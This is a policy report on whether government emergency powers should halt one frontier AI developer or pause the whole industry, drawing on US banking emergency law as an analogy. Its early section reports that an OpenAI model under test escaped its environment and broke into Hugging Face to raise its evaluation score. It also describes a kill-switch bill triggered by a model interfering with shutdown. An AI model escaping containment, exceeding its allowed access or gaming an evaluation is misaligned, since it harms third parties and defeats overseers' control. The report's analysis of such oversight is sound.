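# Halting one AI developer or pausing the whole industry: the choice of target in emergency powers

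## What does it mean to halt one AI developer, or to pause the industry?

Emergency powers over artificial intelligence are legal powers that let a government stop work on an AI system when ordinary procedure would take too long. They concern frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A halt is a government order that temporarily stops the training, internal use or release of AI models. A legislature that provides for halts has to decide which companies an order can cover. A firm-specific order names one company, while an industry-wide pause binds every developer that meets a general description, such as training models with more than a stated amount of computing power. In July 2026 Congress still had no agreed federal framework for AI, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026),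 and a month earlier the Commerce Department had used export controls to temporarily block access to new models from the developer Anthropic.

That July, a model that OpenAI was testing got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, in an effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training. Suppose instead that OpenAI had carried on training, that several rivals were a few weeks behind it, and that an official had the power to step in. An order against OpenAI alone would stop the one model known to be dangerous, but within weeks a rival might finish a model with the same abilities and perhaps the same faults, and it would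 pick up OpenAI's customers in the meantime. An order against every developer would prevent that, but it would also stop companies whose models had attacked nobody.

### Four features of a halt

Halts differ in whom they bind, what they stop, what triggers them and how long they last, so two people who both favor "a pause" may disagree on all four.

A pause could cover one developer, all American developers, or developers in China as well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi interpreted this as an objection to a pause by Anthropic or American companies that China did not follow, and asked Amodei to say whether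 he would want a pause that included all relevant parties. The distinction matters here because an "industry-wide" pause under American law covers only the developers that American law can reach.

A halt may stop training, internal use, release, or some mixture of these. Anthropic chose to limit two of them in separate steps. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company delayed pre-training of its next model, the long first stage of learning from a very large dataset, until at least January 2027. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. No government ordered either step, so neither is a halt in the sense used here, but an official could order one without the other.

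Internal use deserves separate treatment because developers use their best models to help build the next ones, and a ban on release would not stop that. According to the Spanish-language summary in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block all three activities where the risk is unacceptable. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance their next frontier models, except for safety work. During that period, a developer could in principle still sell customers access to the model.

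A pause on training need not close a company's business either. The simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, is a temporary stop to all improvement of frontier models, including those that companies keep to themselves. One way to enforce it would be to make each company use all its computing power for inference, that is, running finished models for outside customers. Companies would then keep earning revenue while frontier training stopped. The group concedes that this would leave two gaps, since companies might generate training data in advance for later use, and their human staff would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

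The trigger is the event or finding that allows an official to act. In the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, the trigger is an incident, such as a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The incident must occur outside structured testing, so lawyers could argue over a case like the Hugging Face breach, which began in an evaluation and ended in another company's systems. Amodei prefers capability thresholds but offers no figures. As Diario TI summarizes his plan, a qualified agency would set the thresholds, and regulators would block models that exceeded them without a matching gain in safety.

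The target of an emergency power depends largely on what triggers it. An incident usually traces back to one company. A capability threshold applies to every developer that reaches it, and if the leading developers are weeks apart, several will reach it at almost the same time.

A halt may run for a set number of days, end when the developer or the government has met some condition, or have no stated end. The effect of its length depends on the lag, which is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. A ninety-day order against a leader whose nearest rival is sixty days behind gives the rival enough time to catch up, while a leader that is a year ahead would keep most of its lead.

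### Seizures, stop orders and pauses

A seizure is when the government takes control of a company or its assets. American law provides for this in finance through the Orderly Liquidation Authority, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It allows the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, to take over a too-big-to-fail institution, with emergency funding if necessary (Zhang, 2026). Taking control does not by itself stop any activity, so a government that had seized an AI developer could shut down its training runs or continue them. A stop order, by contrast, leaves the company with its owners but temporarily bars them from doing certain things with it.

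| | Seizure | Stop order to one company | Industry-wide pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | One named company | One named company | Every developer that meets a general description |
| What it stops | Nothing automatically; the government decides as the new controller | Listed activities; the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives lists running the model, user access and the whole system | Improvement of frontier models, in the AI Futures Project version; sales of existing models continue |
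| What sets it off | In finance, the company's failure | An incident with that company's model | A capability level or a general finding of danger; no company need be at fault |
| How long it lasts | Until the government sells or winds down the company | The House bill sets no end date | Until rules are ready under which training can resume |

The House bill's list of actions does not mention training. The Secretary of Homeland Security may order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, including actions not on the list, but a developer told to stop a training run could argue that Congress meant something narrower.

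Much of the public debate uses a looser word, "pacing". It spread in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools to "pace" automated AI research. The AI Futures Project takes the word to mean control over when AI above a given capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. IFP, a policy think tank, calls the term vague and proposes that it mean naming in advance the kinds of automated research that carry severe risk, setting thresholds for them, and shifting money and computing power elsewhere only if developers cross one. Capabilities might still improve much faster under that reading than they do today, so a pause is just one way to pace the industry, and a drastic one.

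### A specific order under a general test

An emergency order can target one company even when the law behind it applies to a whole class of companies. The House bill applies to any company that offers a large AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Once an incident has occurred, however, the order goes only to "the covered entity at issue".

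A rule written for all developers above a threshold may apply to only one company. The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown based on computing power would affect all frontier companies equally, and that a government could not use it to punish a company it dislikes. This is true of a rule that, for example, reserves the same share of every company's computing power for outside customers. The argument is weaker when someone has to define "frontier company", because an official with a grudge could write the definition to cover a single firm.

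### Who the frontier developers are

Observers in 2026 disagree about how many frontier developers there are, and their counts vary with their purposes. David Sacks, chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the lowest count in September, when he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a "duopoly on frontier intelligence" (post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). A count of two suits his argument that the companies could slow down without anyone's permission. The AI Futures Project assumes three companies in a risk calculation, without naming them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, writes of roughly five.

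The companies named also vary from source to source. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) studied Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, selected as the five most vocal major developers, not necessarily the five most capable. A group of consumers who sued in September over an alleged agreement to slow AI development named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Recent evidence suggests that Google belongs among the leading developers. In late November, thezvi's *AI #196* reported remarkably positive feedback on Google's new model, Gemini Neon, in the same weeks that OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2.

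A reasonable working count for late 2026 is three leading companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A broad definition might also include other American developers, such as Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Companies and institutes in several countries are further behind. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

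With so few companies, it is hard to distinguish halting one firm from pausing the industry. Halting one of three leaders stops a third of the frontier by number of companies, or half if Sacks is right. An order to the whole industry might go to only three companies, all of them already known to the official issuing it. A threshold set just above the second-best model would be worded generally but bind only one developer. General rules protect companies against favoritism partly because the people who write them cannot easily foresee everyone they will affect. That protection is weaker in this industry because the rule writers can foresee it.

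### The comparison with banking, and four standards

Banking law is the usual comparison because it has long dealt with a few large firms whose troubles can spread to everyone else. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI law should cover large developers as companies rather than target particular models or uses. They point to financial services and insurance, where risky products also change faster than product rules can. In mid-2026 the White House was reviewing a plan for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision, according to Lawfare, citing Bloomberg. Amodei modeled his plan for outside evaluators inside each company on bank supervision. Banking law also treats the choice of target differently depending on the power used. Since 2010 the Federal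 Reserve may make emergency loans only through programs open to many firms, but the government may still seize a single failing financial firm. The comparison is limited because a loan helps a firm while a halt burdens it, and a rule against favoring one firm does not automatically imply a rule against restraining one.

This report judges the two kinds of halt by four standards. One is competition, which either kind can distort by shifting customers, capital or staff between rivals for reasons other than their merits. Bellamy fears that an industry-wide freeze would hand the market to whoever had the strongest model when it began, whereas an order against the leader alone would help all its rivals.

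Fairness concerns who bears the burden and whether they did anything to deserve it. IFP asks that policy avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious developers. A pause that stops careful and careless companies alike may fail that test, and so may an order against a company that reported its own incident while a rival kept quiet about a similar one. Legal defensibility is the likelihood that a court would uphold an order. It depends on whether a statute authorizes the order, whether the official can give reasons for it, and whether the company gets the hearing and equal treatment the law requires.

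The last standard is the effect on race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move fast so that others don't overtake it. Axios describes the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma in which all of them might be better off slowing together, but each falls behind if it slows alone. A firm-specific order forces one company to slow alone. An industry-wide pause removes that problem among American developers but not between them and Chinese ones.

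## Why may the Federal Reserve lend in a crisis only through programs open to many firms?

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, normally lends only to banks. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it lend more widely in an emergency. Congress added the section in July 1932, after thousands of banks had failed and many surviving banks had grown cautious. Wheelock's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers* recounts that Fed officials worried about creditworthy borrowers who could not find loans to keep their businesses running.

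The Fed's emergency lending power originally covered "any individual, partnership, or corporation", and in 2008 it still came with few conditions. Five of the seven Fed governors had to find "unusual and exigent circumstances". The borrower had to be unable to get adequate credit from other banks and offer security that satisfied the regional Reserve Bank making the loan. The Congressional Research Service's report *Federal Reserve*, updated in March 2020, counts 123 loans to nonfinancial companies between 1932 and 1936, worth $1.5 million in total. After that, the Fed lent nothing to nonbanks under this power until 2008.

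### The loans for Bear Stearns and AIG

In 2008 the Fed used Section 13(3) to set up six programs for whole classes of borrowers, such as companies that issue commercial paper, a form of short-term corporate debt. It also used the section to make special arrangements for four firms it considered too big to fail: Bear Stearns, AIG, Citigroup and Bank of America.

Bear Stearns was an investment bank with heavy mortgage losses, and by March 2008 it could no longer renew its short-term borrowing. On March 14 the Fed lent $12.9 billion through JPMorgan Chase to keep Bear Stearns operating. Two days later JPMorgan agreed to buy the firm but did not want some of the firm's mortgage assets, so the Fed created a company called Maiden Lane and lent it $28.82 billion to buy them. JPMorgan put in $1.15 billion and would bear losses up to that amount, and the Fed would bear any beyond that. This was formally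 a loan, as Section 13(3) required, but the Fed controlled the borrower.

On September 16, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Fed offered the insurance group AIG a two-year credit line of up to $85 billion. The interest rate was 8.5 percentage points above LIBOR, then a standard benchmark for lending between banks. The government also received rights to buy up to 79.9 percent of AIG. In November, officials feared that these harsh terms would make AIG fail, so they cut the interest margin by 5.5 points, extended the loan to five years and replaced a supplementary loan with purchases of up to $52.5 billion of AIG's troubled assets.

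Borrowers repaid all the Section 13(3) loans from the 2008 financial crisis with interest, so taxpayers lost nothing. The Fed earned more than $30 billion on the loans, over half of it from AIG. Members of Congress objected instead to how the Fed had chosen whom to help and to what other firms would learn from it.

One objection to lending to individual firms was favoritism. The Fed helped JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns but declined to help Barclays buy Lehman, a similar firm. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman at the time, later testified that Lehman's collateral was inadequate, though the Congressional Research Service points out that some of the Fed's other rescues raised the same concern. Favoritism is also a worry when an official can choose which AI developer to halt.

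Another reason was moral hazard, the tendency of firms to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that big institutions that could count on cheap Fed money in a crisis had less reason to manage their risks carefully. The argument explains little about the years before 2008, because nonbanks had no precedent for expecting a rescue, but it is stronger now that the precedent exists. It applies differently to AI, because a developer that expects a halt after a dangerous incident has a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to conceal any that occur.

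Critics also objected that Congress had no vote on the loans. Five governors could commit tens of billions of dollars to one company. Mark Calabria of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Fed's assistance "ad hoc", and the economist Allan Meltzer wanted both houses of Congress to vote before public money was committed.

Hamilton (2014), in *House and Senate Members Ask Fed to Tighten Emergency Lending Proposals*, reports a letter from members of both parties that put the emergency loans at more than $13 trillion, mostly to a select group of large institutions at below-market rates. But the amount outstanding under Section 13(3) never exceeded $710 billion. A running total is far higher because it counts an overnight loan again each time the borrower renews it. The Congressional Research Service also rejects the general claim that the rates were below market, because the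 Fed charged more than market benchmarks, although its own monetary policy had pushed those benchmarks very low.

### What Congress changed in 2010

Section 1101 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, rewrote the Federal Reserve's emergency lending power. The Fed added detail in a rule that took effect in January 2016.

| | Before 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Fed rule (2015) |
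|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | Any individual, partnership or corporation | Participants in a program with broad-based eligibility | At least five eligible participants |
| Rescue of particular firms | No bar | No program built for "a single and specific company" | No program built for "one or more" specific companies |
| Solvency | No express test | No loans to firms in bankruptcy or similar proceedings | Also none to firms that have generally not paid undisputed debts for 90 days, or that the Fed finds insolvent |
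| Collateral | Security that satisfies the Reserve Bank | Enough to protect taxpayers from losses | A value assigned no later than the time of the loan |
| Approval | Five governors | Five governors and the Treasury Secretary | The same, and again for each renewal |
| Interest | Rules for ordinary Fed lending | No major change | A penalty rate |
| Duration | No fixed limit | A "timely and orderly" end | One year, renewable, with a review every six months |

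Congress mainly changed who could borrow. According to the notes to the U.S. Code, it replaced "any individual, partnership, or corporation" with "any participant in any program or facility with broad-based eligibility". The Act did not define how broad a program had to be, but it ruled out two kinds. The Fed may not set up a program to take assets off a single company's books, as it did with a loan for Bear Stearns in 2008, or to keep a single company out of bankruptcy, as it did with a loan to AIG that year.

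The Act also limits programs to "providing liquidity to the financial system, and not to aid a failing financial company". A firm has a liquidity problem when its assets are sound but it cannot turn them into cash in time to pay its debts. It is insolvent when its assets are worth less than its debts. In a panic, lenders cannot tell which firms are sound, so they withdraw from all of them. A central bank can solve that problem by offering short-term loans to the whole market, without deciding which firm deserves to survive. Lending cannot cure insolvency, and officials who rescue a single firm usually have to guess quickly whether it is insolvent.

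The solvency clause bars loans to any firm in an insolvency proceeding, though the Fed may rely on the borrower's written certificate that it is solvent. The collateral clause requires each Reserve Bank to assign a "lendable value" to whatever the borrower pledges. If the Fed loses money on a borrower that later enters the government's liquidation process, the Fed's claim ranks equally with debts to the Treasury.

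Congress required the Treasury Secretary, who answers to the president, to approve each program in advance, rather than voting on each one itself. The Fed must also give the responsible committees the borrowers' names, the amounts and the terms within seven days, and update that information every 30 days. The Fed's chair can ask in writing that only the committees' leaders see the names and amounts, but the public learns them within a year of the program's end. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, may check the programs for favoritism.

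### The five-firm minimum

In December 2013, the Fed published a draft rule that largely copied the Act's wording. Fewer than a dozen commenters responded, and several objected that a law prohibiting a program for "a single and specific company" might allow a program for two. In *Final amendments to the emergency lending provisions to implement the Dodd-Frank Act*, a memo to the Fed's governors, Fed lawyers Alvarez, Schaffer and colleagues (2015) summarized the commenters' concern that the Fed could evade the limit "by helping two failing firms in a single program".

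The Federal Reserve's governors voted 5–0 on November 30, 2015, to adopt a rule on emergency lending, according to SIFMA's *Federal Reserve Approves Final Rule on 13 (3) Emergency Lending* (2015). At least five persons or companies must be eligible for a program, and no program may have the purpose of helping "one or more" specific companies avoid bankruptcy. In its explanation of the rule, the Federal Reserve (2015) said it could no longer set up one program for both Bear Stearns and AIG. A program designed to save six or seven specific failing firms would also be unlawful, even though it would meet the minimum of five.

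The ban on bankruptcy rescues therefore limits the Fed more than the five-firm minimum does. Five is a low minimum for American finance, and the Fed gave no calculation for it. A bill then before Congress had proposed the same number.

The rule also bars a healthy firm from borrowing in order to lend the money to an insolvent one. The Congressional Research Service reads this as covering arrangements like the one the Fed used in 2008, when JPMorgan acted as an intermediary between the Fed and Bear Stearns.

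The penalty rate goes back to Walter Bagehot, a Victorian economist who advised central banks to lend freely in a panic, against good collateral, at a high rate. The rule requires a rate above the market rate "in normal circumstances". Suppose a company usually borrows at 3 percent, but frightened lenders now demand 9 percent. A Fed loan at 5 percent would count as a penalty, yet it would be much cheaper than borrowing from those lenders. Once the market rate fell back to 3 percent, the company could save money by repaying the Fed. The penalty rate therefore limits how long a borrower benefits, but during the panic a firm that can use the program still has an advantage over one that can't.

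### A program for five firms that only one needs

Suppose five firms deal in a certain kind of bond, one of them is running out of cash, and the Fed opens a lending program to all five. The program's legality depends on the state of the market and on why the Fed opened it.

The Fed counts a firm as eligible only if it meets all the program's terms, so it could not reach the minimum of five by inviting four firms that lacked the required collateral. A firm that qualifies but does not want to borrow still counts, so a program can still meet the minimum if only one of the five wants a loan.

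Before lending, a Reserve Bank must also have evidence that participants cannot get adequate credit elsewhere. That evidence may come from conditions in the market as a whole. If lending against these bonds has stopped for everyone, all five firms can meet the condition, including four that have enough cash for now. But if only one firm has lost its lenders' trust, the other four can still borrow privately. On a strict reading, they would be ineligible, leaving the program with one eligible firm instead of five.

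The Fed may create a program to support the bond market, but not to keep a weak firm out of bankruptcy, even if many firms could join. Officials rarely write down an unlawful purpose, so a reviewer would have to infer it from the program's timing or from terms that match one firm's assets. The weak firm must also be solvent, but the Fed can accept a certificate of solvency from its chief executive.

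Borrowing in a lawful program can be uneven, as two programs from 2008 show. The Fed opened its lending program for primary dealers, the firms that trade government securities with it, on March 16, 2008, the day JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns. Eighteen firms eventually used it, but Bear Stearns did much of the early borrowing. In another program, which helped money market funds sell commercial paper, two banks handled 92 percent of the credit, though they were acting as intermediaries for the funds. When the Fed explained its 2015 rule, it named both programs as examples of what it may still do.

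Senators Elizabeth Warren and David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, wanted a stricter test. According to *Warren, Vitter Introduce Bailout Prevention Act* (2015), from Warren's office, their bill would have permitted only programs that allow five or more institutions "to participate in a significant manner". That would rule out a program offering one large loan and four token ones, but it might still permit a program in which all five institutions could borrow heavily and four chose not to.

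A five-firm minimum would fit AI badly. With three leading developers, a pause could reach five only by including companies that are well behind, which would make it look broader without changing whom it mainly affected. The purpose test, and the practice of counting only firms that meet every term, would be more useful against an order worded generally but aimed at one company.

### The limit in practice: 2020 and 2023

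The ban on single-firm loans did not stop the Fed from acting quickly or on a large scale in the pandemic, the ban's first major test. In March 2020 the Fed opened six programs under Section 13(3), for commercial paper, primary dealers, money market funds, new corporate bonds, existing corporate bonds, and securities backed by consumer and business loans. Three revived programs from 2008. The Treasury pledged $10 billion against losses in each, except the one for primary dealers. The St. Louis Fed's *The Fed's Emergency Lending Powers Explained* describes later programs that supported loans to small and medium-sized businesses and to state and local governments.

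The 2010 reform stopped the Fed from choosing a single firm to lend to, but the Fed still sets the terms that decide which firms qualify. The corporate bond programs at first accepted only investment-grade debt, which excluded companies rated just below that level that may have needed the money more. In 2008, the Fed set a minimum loan of $10 million in its program for asset-backed securities, which in effect excluded small investors. *Revising the Legal Framework for Non Bank Emergency Lending* (2021), the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's review of the pandemic lending, lists "picking winners and losers" among the problems of Section 13(3).

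Congress left itself freer than the Fed to aid particular companies. The CARES Act, the relief law of March 27, 2020, provided at least $454 billion to support Fed programs, which still had to comply with Section 13(3). It set aside another $46 billion for particular industries: up to $25 billion for passenger airlines and related businesses, $4 billion for cargo airlines and $17 billion for companies critical to national security. The Treasury made those loans itself and could negotiate with each company separately. The Fed's corporate bond programs excluded companies that received direct federal pandemic aid.

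Elected members of Congress chose which industries got special help, while the Fed was limited to general programs. This division answers the 2008 complaint that nobody had voted on such help, though favoritism is still possible because legislators can have favorites too. In December 2020, Congress ended the lending that CARES Act money had supported and stated that the new law otherwise left the Fed's Section 13(3) power as it had been the day before the CARES Act.

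The Fed created the Bank Term Funding Program after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. Both had many depositors with balances above the insurance limit, and the Fed feared runs on other banks whose bonds had lost value as interest rates rose. On March 12 the Fed offered loans of up to one year to banks, savings associations and credit unions generally. It valued their government-backed bonds at face value, so a $100 bond that would sell for $85 could support a $100 loan. The program stopped making new loans in March 2024.

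The failure of two banks prompted the program, but neither could borrow from it because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had already taken them over. Thousands of other institutions could. This is close to what Congress had in mind in 2010, because trouble at particular firms led to help for the firms that might be next. However, the program generously valued bonds at face value, which helped most the banks that had managed their interest-rate risk worst, so broad eligibility did not remove moral hazard.

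### Too strict or too loose?

Bernanke has mixed views on the limit. In *Warren-Vitter and the lender of last resort* (Brookings, 2015), he wrote that he had been "delighted" to see the Fed lose the job of rescuing giant failing firms. He explained that the Fed had lent to rescue Bear Stearns and AIG only because the law gave the government no safe way to wind such firms down. The Dodd-Frank Act then created one, the Orderly Liquidation Authority.

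By September 2018 Bernanke was more worried. In a New York Times article that month, he, Henry Paulson, who was Treasury Secretary in 2008, and Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed in 2008 and later the Treasury, said that Congress had removed tools that were crucial in the panic. Martens and Martens (2018), fierce critics of the bailouts, quote them as saying, "It's time to bring them back." Reg Report's *former fed treasury leaders voice confidence in regulators ability to address future* (2018) shows that their examples went beyond loans to single firms and included both the Fed's emergency lending and the FDIC's lost power to guarantee bank debt across the board.

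The argument for restoring single-firm loans is strongest when a solvent firm is the only one in trouble. No market has frozen, so a general program is hard to justify. If private lenders will not help, the firm may fail even though its assets exceed its debts, and its failure may start a panic that a broad program would then have to stop. Lehman's bankruptcy is the usual example, though Lehman may not have been solvent. Jerome Powell, then a Fed governor, argued that nobody can predict where the next threat will emerge, so the Fed needs flexibility. But he also thought the Dodd-Frank limits "struck a reasonable balance", and objected only to further limits.

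Warren and Vitter wanted to go further. Besides their test of significant participation, they would have required regulators to certify each borrower's solvency and publish the analysis, and required an interest rate at least five percentage points above the Treasury's own borrowing rate. The Fed could have departed from the breadth or interest-rate requirements only if Congress approved within 30 days. In *Warren, Vitter* (2015), a statement her office published when the Fed adopted its final rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren welcomed the changes but said that loopholes still allowed a "back-door bailout". Jeb Hensarling, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, agreed that the rule could still allow bailouts, according to *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Emergency Lending* (Labonte and Murphy 2016). Others wanted to abolish the power altogether, as Michel (2015)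 urged in *End -- Don't Mend -- The Fed's Emergency Lending*.

Bernanke replied that the bill would worsen the stigma of borrowing from the Fed. In 2007, a run on the British lender Northern Rock began almost as soon as the BBC reported that it had borrowed from the Bank of England. If the Fed had to publish solvency analyses immediately and charge a very high rate, he argued, sound firms would refuse to borrow, and a broad program that nobody joins cannot stop a panic. He compared the bill to closing the fire department to encourage fire safety. His objection is serious, but it applies to disclosure and price, not to the ban on lending to a single failing company. In 2015, neither he nor Warren wanted the Fed to have that power, and Bernanke had accepted its loss as part of the bargain that created the Orderly Liquidation Authority.

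## Why may the government still seize a single financial firm?

Before 2010 the FDIC could take over and close only insured banks. It had no such power over bank holding companies, investment banks like Lehman Brothers or insurance groups like AIG. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the Orderly Liquidation Authority, extended the power to other failing financial companies. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) calls it a backup for cases in which bankruptcy would seriously harm American financial stability.

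The government can use this power only on a "financial company", which the U.S. Code defines as a bank holding company, a nonbank firm that the Fed supervises, or another company that earns at least 85 percent of its revenue from financial activities. An older law covers insured banks. An AI developer that makes its money by selling access to its models falls outside the definition, however large its debts, so the government would need a different statute to seize one.

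### How a seizure begins

Officials call the procedure the "three keys" process because three authorities must agree. For a bank holding company, the first two are the Fed's governors and the FDIC's board. Each needs a two-thirds vote of its serving members, which means five of seven governors and four of five FDIC directors when every seat is full. If the company is mainly a stockbroker, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC. If it is mainly an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office, a part of the Treasury, must approve instead.

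The two bodies send the Treasury Secretary a written recommendation about the company. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* requires them to assess how close the company is to default, how a default would affect financial stability and poor and minority communities, whether a private buyer might save it, and why bankruptcy would be unsuitable.

The Secretary must give the third approval, after consulting the president and making seven findings. Four concern the company itself: it is in default or in danger of default, no private rescue is available, regulators have ordered it to convert into shares all the debt they can require it to convert, and it meets the definition of a financial company. The other three concern consequences: the company's failure under ordinary law would seriously harm financial stability, a seizure would avoid or reduce that harm, and the effect on creditors,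 shareholders and trading partners is appropriate given that benefit.

A company counts as in default or in danger of it in any of four situations:

- A bankruptcy case has begun or is likely to begin promptly.
- Losses have consumed nearly all its capital or are likely to, with no reasonable prospect of avoiding this.
- Its assets are worth less than its debts, or are likely to be.
- It cannot pay its debts in the normal course of business, or is likely to become unable to.

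The word "likely" appears in all four conditions, so officials may act before the company has failed. According to the FDIC, waiting gives a troubled firm time to recover, but it also uses up the cash and capital that would make an orderly closure possible.

If the company's directors consent, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver, to take control of the company and settle its debts. Directors who consent in good faith are not liable to shareholders or creditors. If they refuse, the Secretary files a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington. The judge has 24 hours to decide whether the Secretary acted arbitrarily in finding that the company was a financial company and was in default or in danger of it. If the judge does not rule in time, the petition succeeds automatically. An appeal does not suspend the liquidation. The judge cannot review the finding that the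 company's failure would endanger the financial system, although that finding involves the most guesswork.

Congress is told about a seizure after it happens. The Secretary must notify congressional leaders and the banking committees within 24 hours of the FDIC's appointment. The FDIC must file a report within 60 days, publish it and update it at least every quarter. The Government Accountability Office also reviews each case.

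### Who bears the losses

The U.S. Code's *Mandatory terms and conditions for all orderly liquidation actions* requires the FDIC to remove the managers and directors responsible for the company's condition. The FDIC may also recover the previous two years' pay from senior executives and directors who were substantially responsible for the failure, or pay from any period if there was fraud. The Code's *Ban on certain activities by senior executives and directors* lets regulators exclude a person from the whole financial industry for at least two years. They must show that the person benefited from their own misconduct, that it contributed to the failure, and that it involved dishonesty or a willful or continuing disregard for the firm's safety.

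The law requires the FDIC to liquidate every company it takes over under Title II and forbids using taxpayers' money to prevent this. Shareholders receive nothing until all other claims are paid, and unsecured creditors take losses in a fixed order. The FDIC may not become a shareholder, so the government could not repeat its 2008 arrangement with AIG.

Parts of a firm can stay open during liquidation. For the largest banking groups, the FDIC plans to put only the parent holding company into receivership. It would move the subsidiaries, which do nearly all the business, into a temporary "bridge" company with new senior managers. Ideally it would start late on a Friday, after American markets close, and have the bridge company ready to operate by Monday morning. It would then sell or wind down parts of the group and return the rest to private owners as one or more smaller firms. The FDIC expects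 this to take nine months or longer. The bridge company may last two years, with up to three one-year extensions.

Customers of a seized firm might therefore notice little, while its owners lost everything, which is roughly the reverse of a stop order.

The bridge company may need cash before it can borrow normally. The FDIC can borrow that cash from the Treasury through the Orderly Liquidation Fund. In the first 30 days it may borrow up to 10 percent of the failed firm's total assets. Once it has valued the assets, the limit becomes 90 percent of the fair value of those available for repayment. For a firm with $1 trillion in assets, the FDIC could borrow $100 billion at first. If it then valued the assets available for repayment at $800 billion, the limit would rise to $720 billion.

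The FDIC normally has 60 months to repay each loan. If sales of the firm's assets do not raise enough, the FDIC must first charge creditors who received more than their share in a liquidation, except where the extra payments kept essential operations running. It then charges other financial companies under the U.S. Code, chiefly those with at least $50 billion in assets, at rates that rise with a company's size and risk. A rival that gains customers from a seized firm may therefore also have to help pay for the seizure.

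### Why the decision concerns one firm

Insolvency is specific to a company, since one bank's debts can exceed its assets while its competitors are sound. Closing the competitors too would only spread the damage. The FDIC therefore keeps no advance list of companies it would seize under Title II. Officials decide about a specific company only as it approaches default.

The findings about consequences depend on the state of the market as well as the firm. The same insolvent firm might go through bankruptcy harmlessly in a calm year but bring down others in a panic, so the Secretary has to judge both. Trouble in the market is not enough by itself, because a healthy company that officials dislike cannot meet the test of default, however nervous its competitors are.

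Before a crisis, the law imposes duties on a whole class of firms, though the government seizes only the one that fails. Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest bank holding companies, and other firms that a council of regulators designates, to prepare "living wills", which are plans for their own orderly failure under ordinary bankruptcy law. Regulators can restrict the growth or activities of a company that does not fix a defective plan.

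The complaint about favoritism in 2008 also has less force against a seizure. A loan to one firm leaves its owners and managers better off than those of rivals that got none. A seizure wipes out the owners' investment and removes the managers responsible for the firm's failure, so no firm has reason to seek one. The FDIC must also determine that its action is necessary for financial stability and is not meant to preserve the company.

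The law still leaves room for favoritism. The FDIC may pay some creditors more than others with similar claims, though its report to Congress must identify them and give the reason. Officials could also favor a firm by declining to seize it. A mistaken seizure does more harm than a mistaken loan because it destroys a company that might have survived. The law requires the votes, findings and consultations partly because seizure is a severe action against one named firm.

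Together with the limits on Fed lending, these provisions let the government close a single firm but require that any help it gives be available to firms generally. The Orderly Liquidation Fund is a partial exception, because it can use public money to support one firm's business, though only after the government has taken the firm from its owners. Alvarez and colleagues explain that the Fed's solvency rule also bars a firm in Title II receivership from the general lending programs.

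This reasoning applies only partly to AI. Like insolvency, an AI incident usually involves one company. But a regulator can test solvency by comparing assets with debts, even if accountants dispute the figures, whereas there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. And the main reason for testing each firm separately no longer applies when several developers reach a dangerous capability around the same time.

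### A power that nobody has used

As of spring 2024, the government had never attempted a resolution under the Orderly Liquidation Authority (Title II), according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *FDIC Report Expresses Confidence in GSIB Resolution* (2024), a law firm's summary of the FDIC's overview. The authority appears to have remained unused through late 2026. The reports that must follow a seizure would make one hard to miss, and there is no sign of one.

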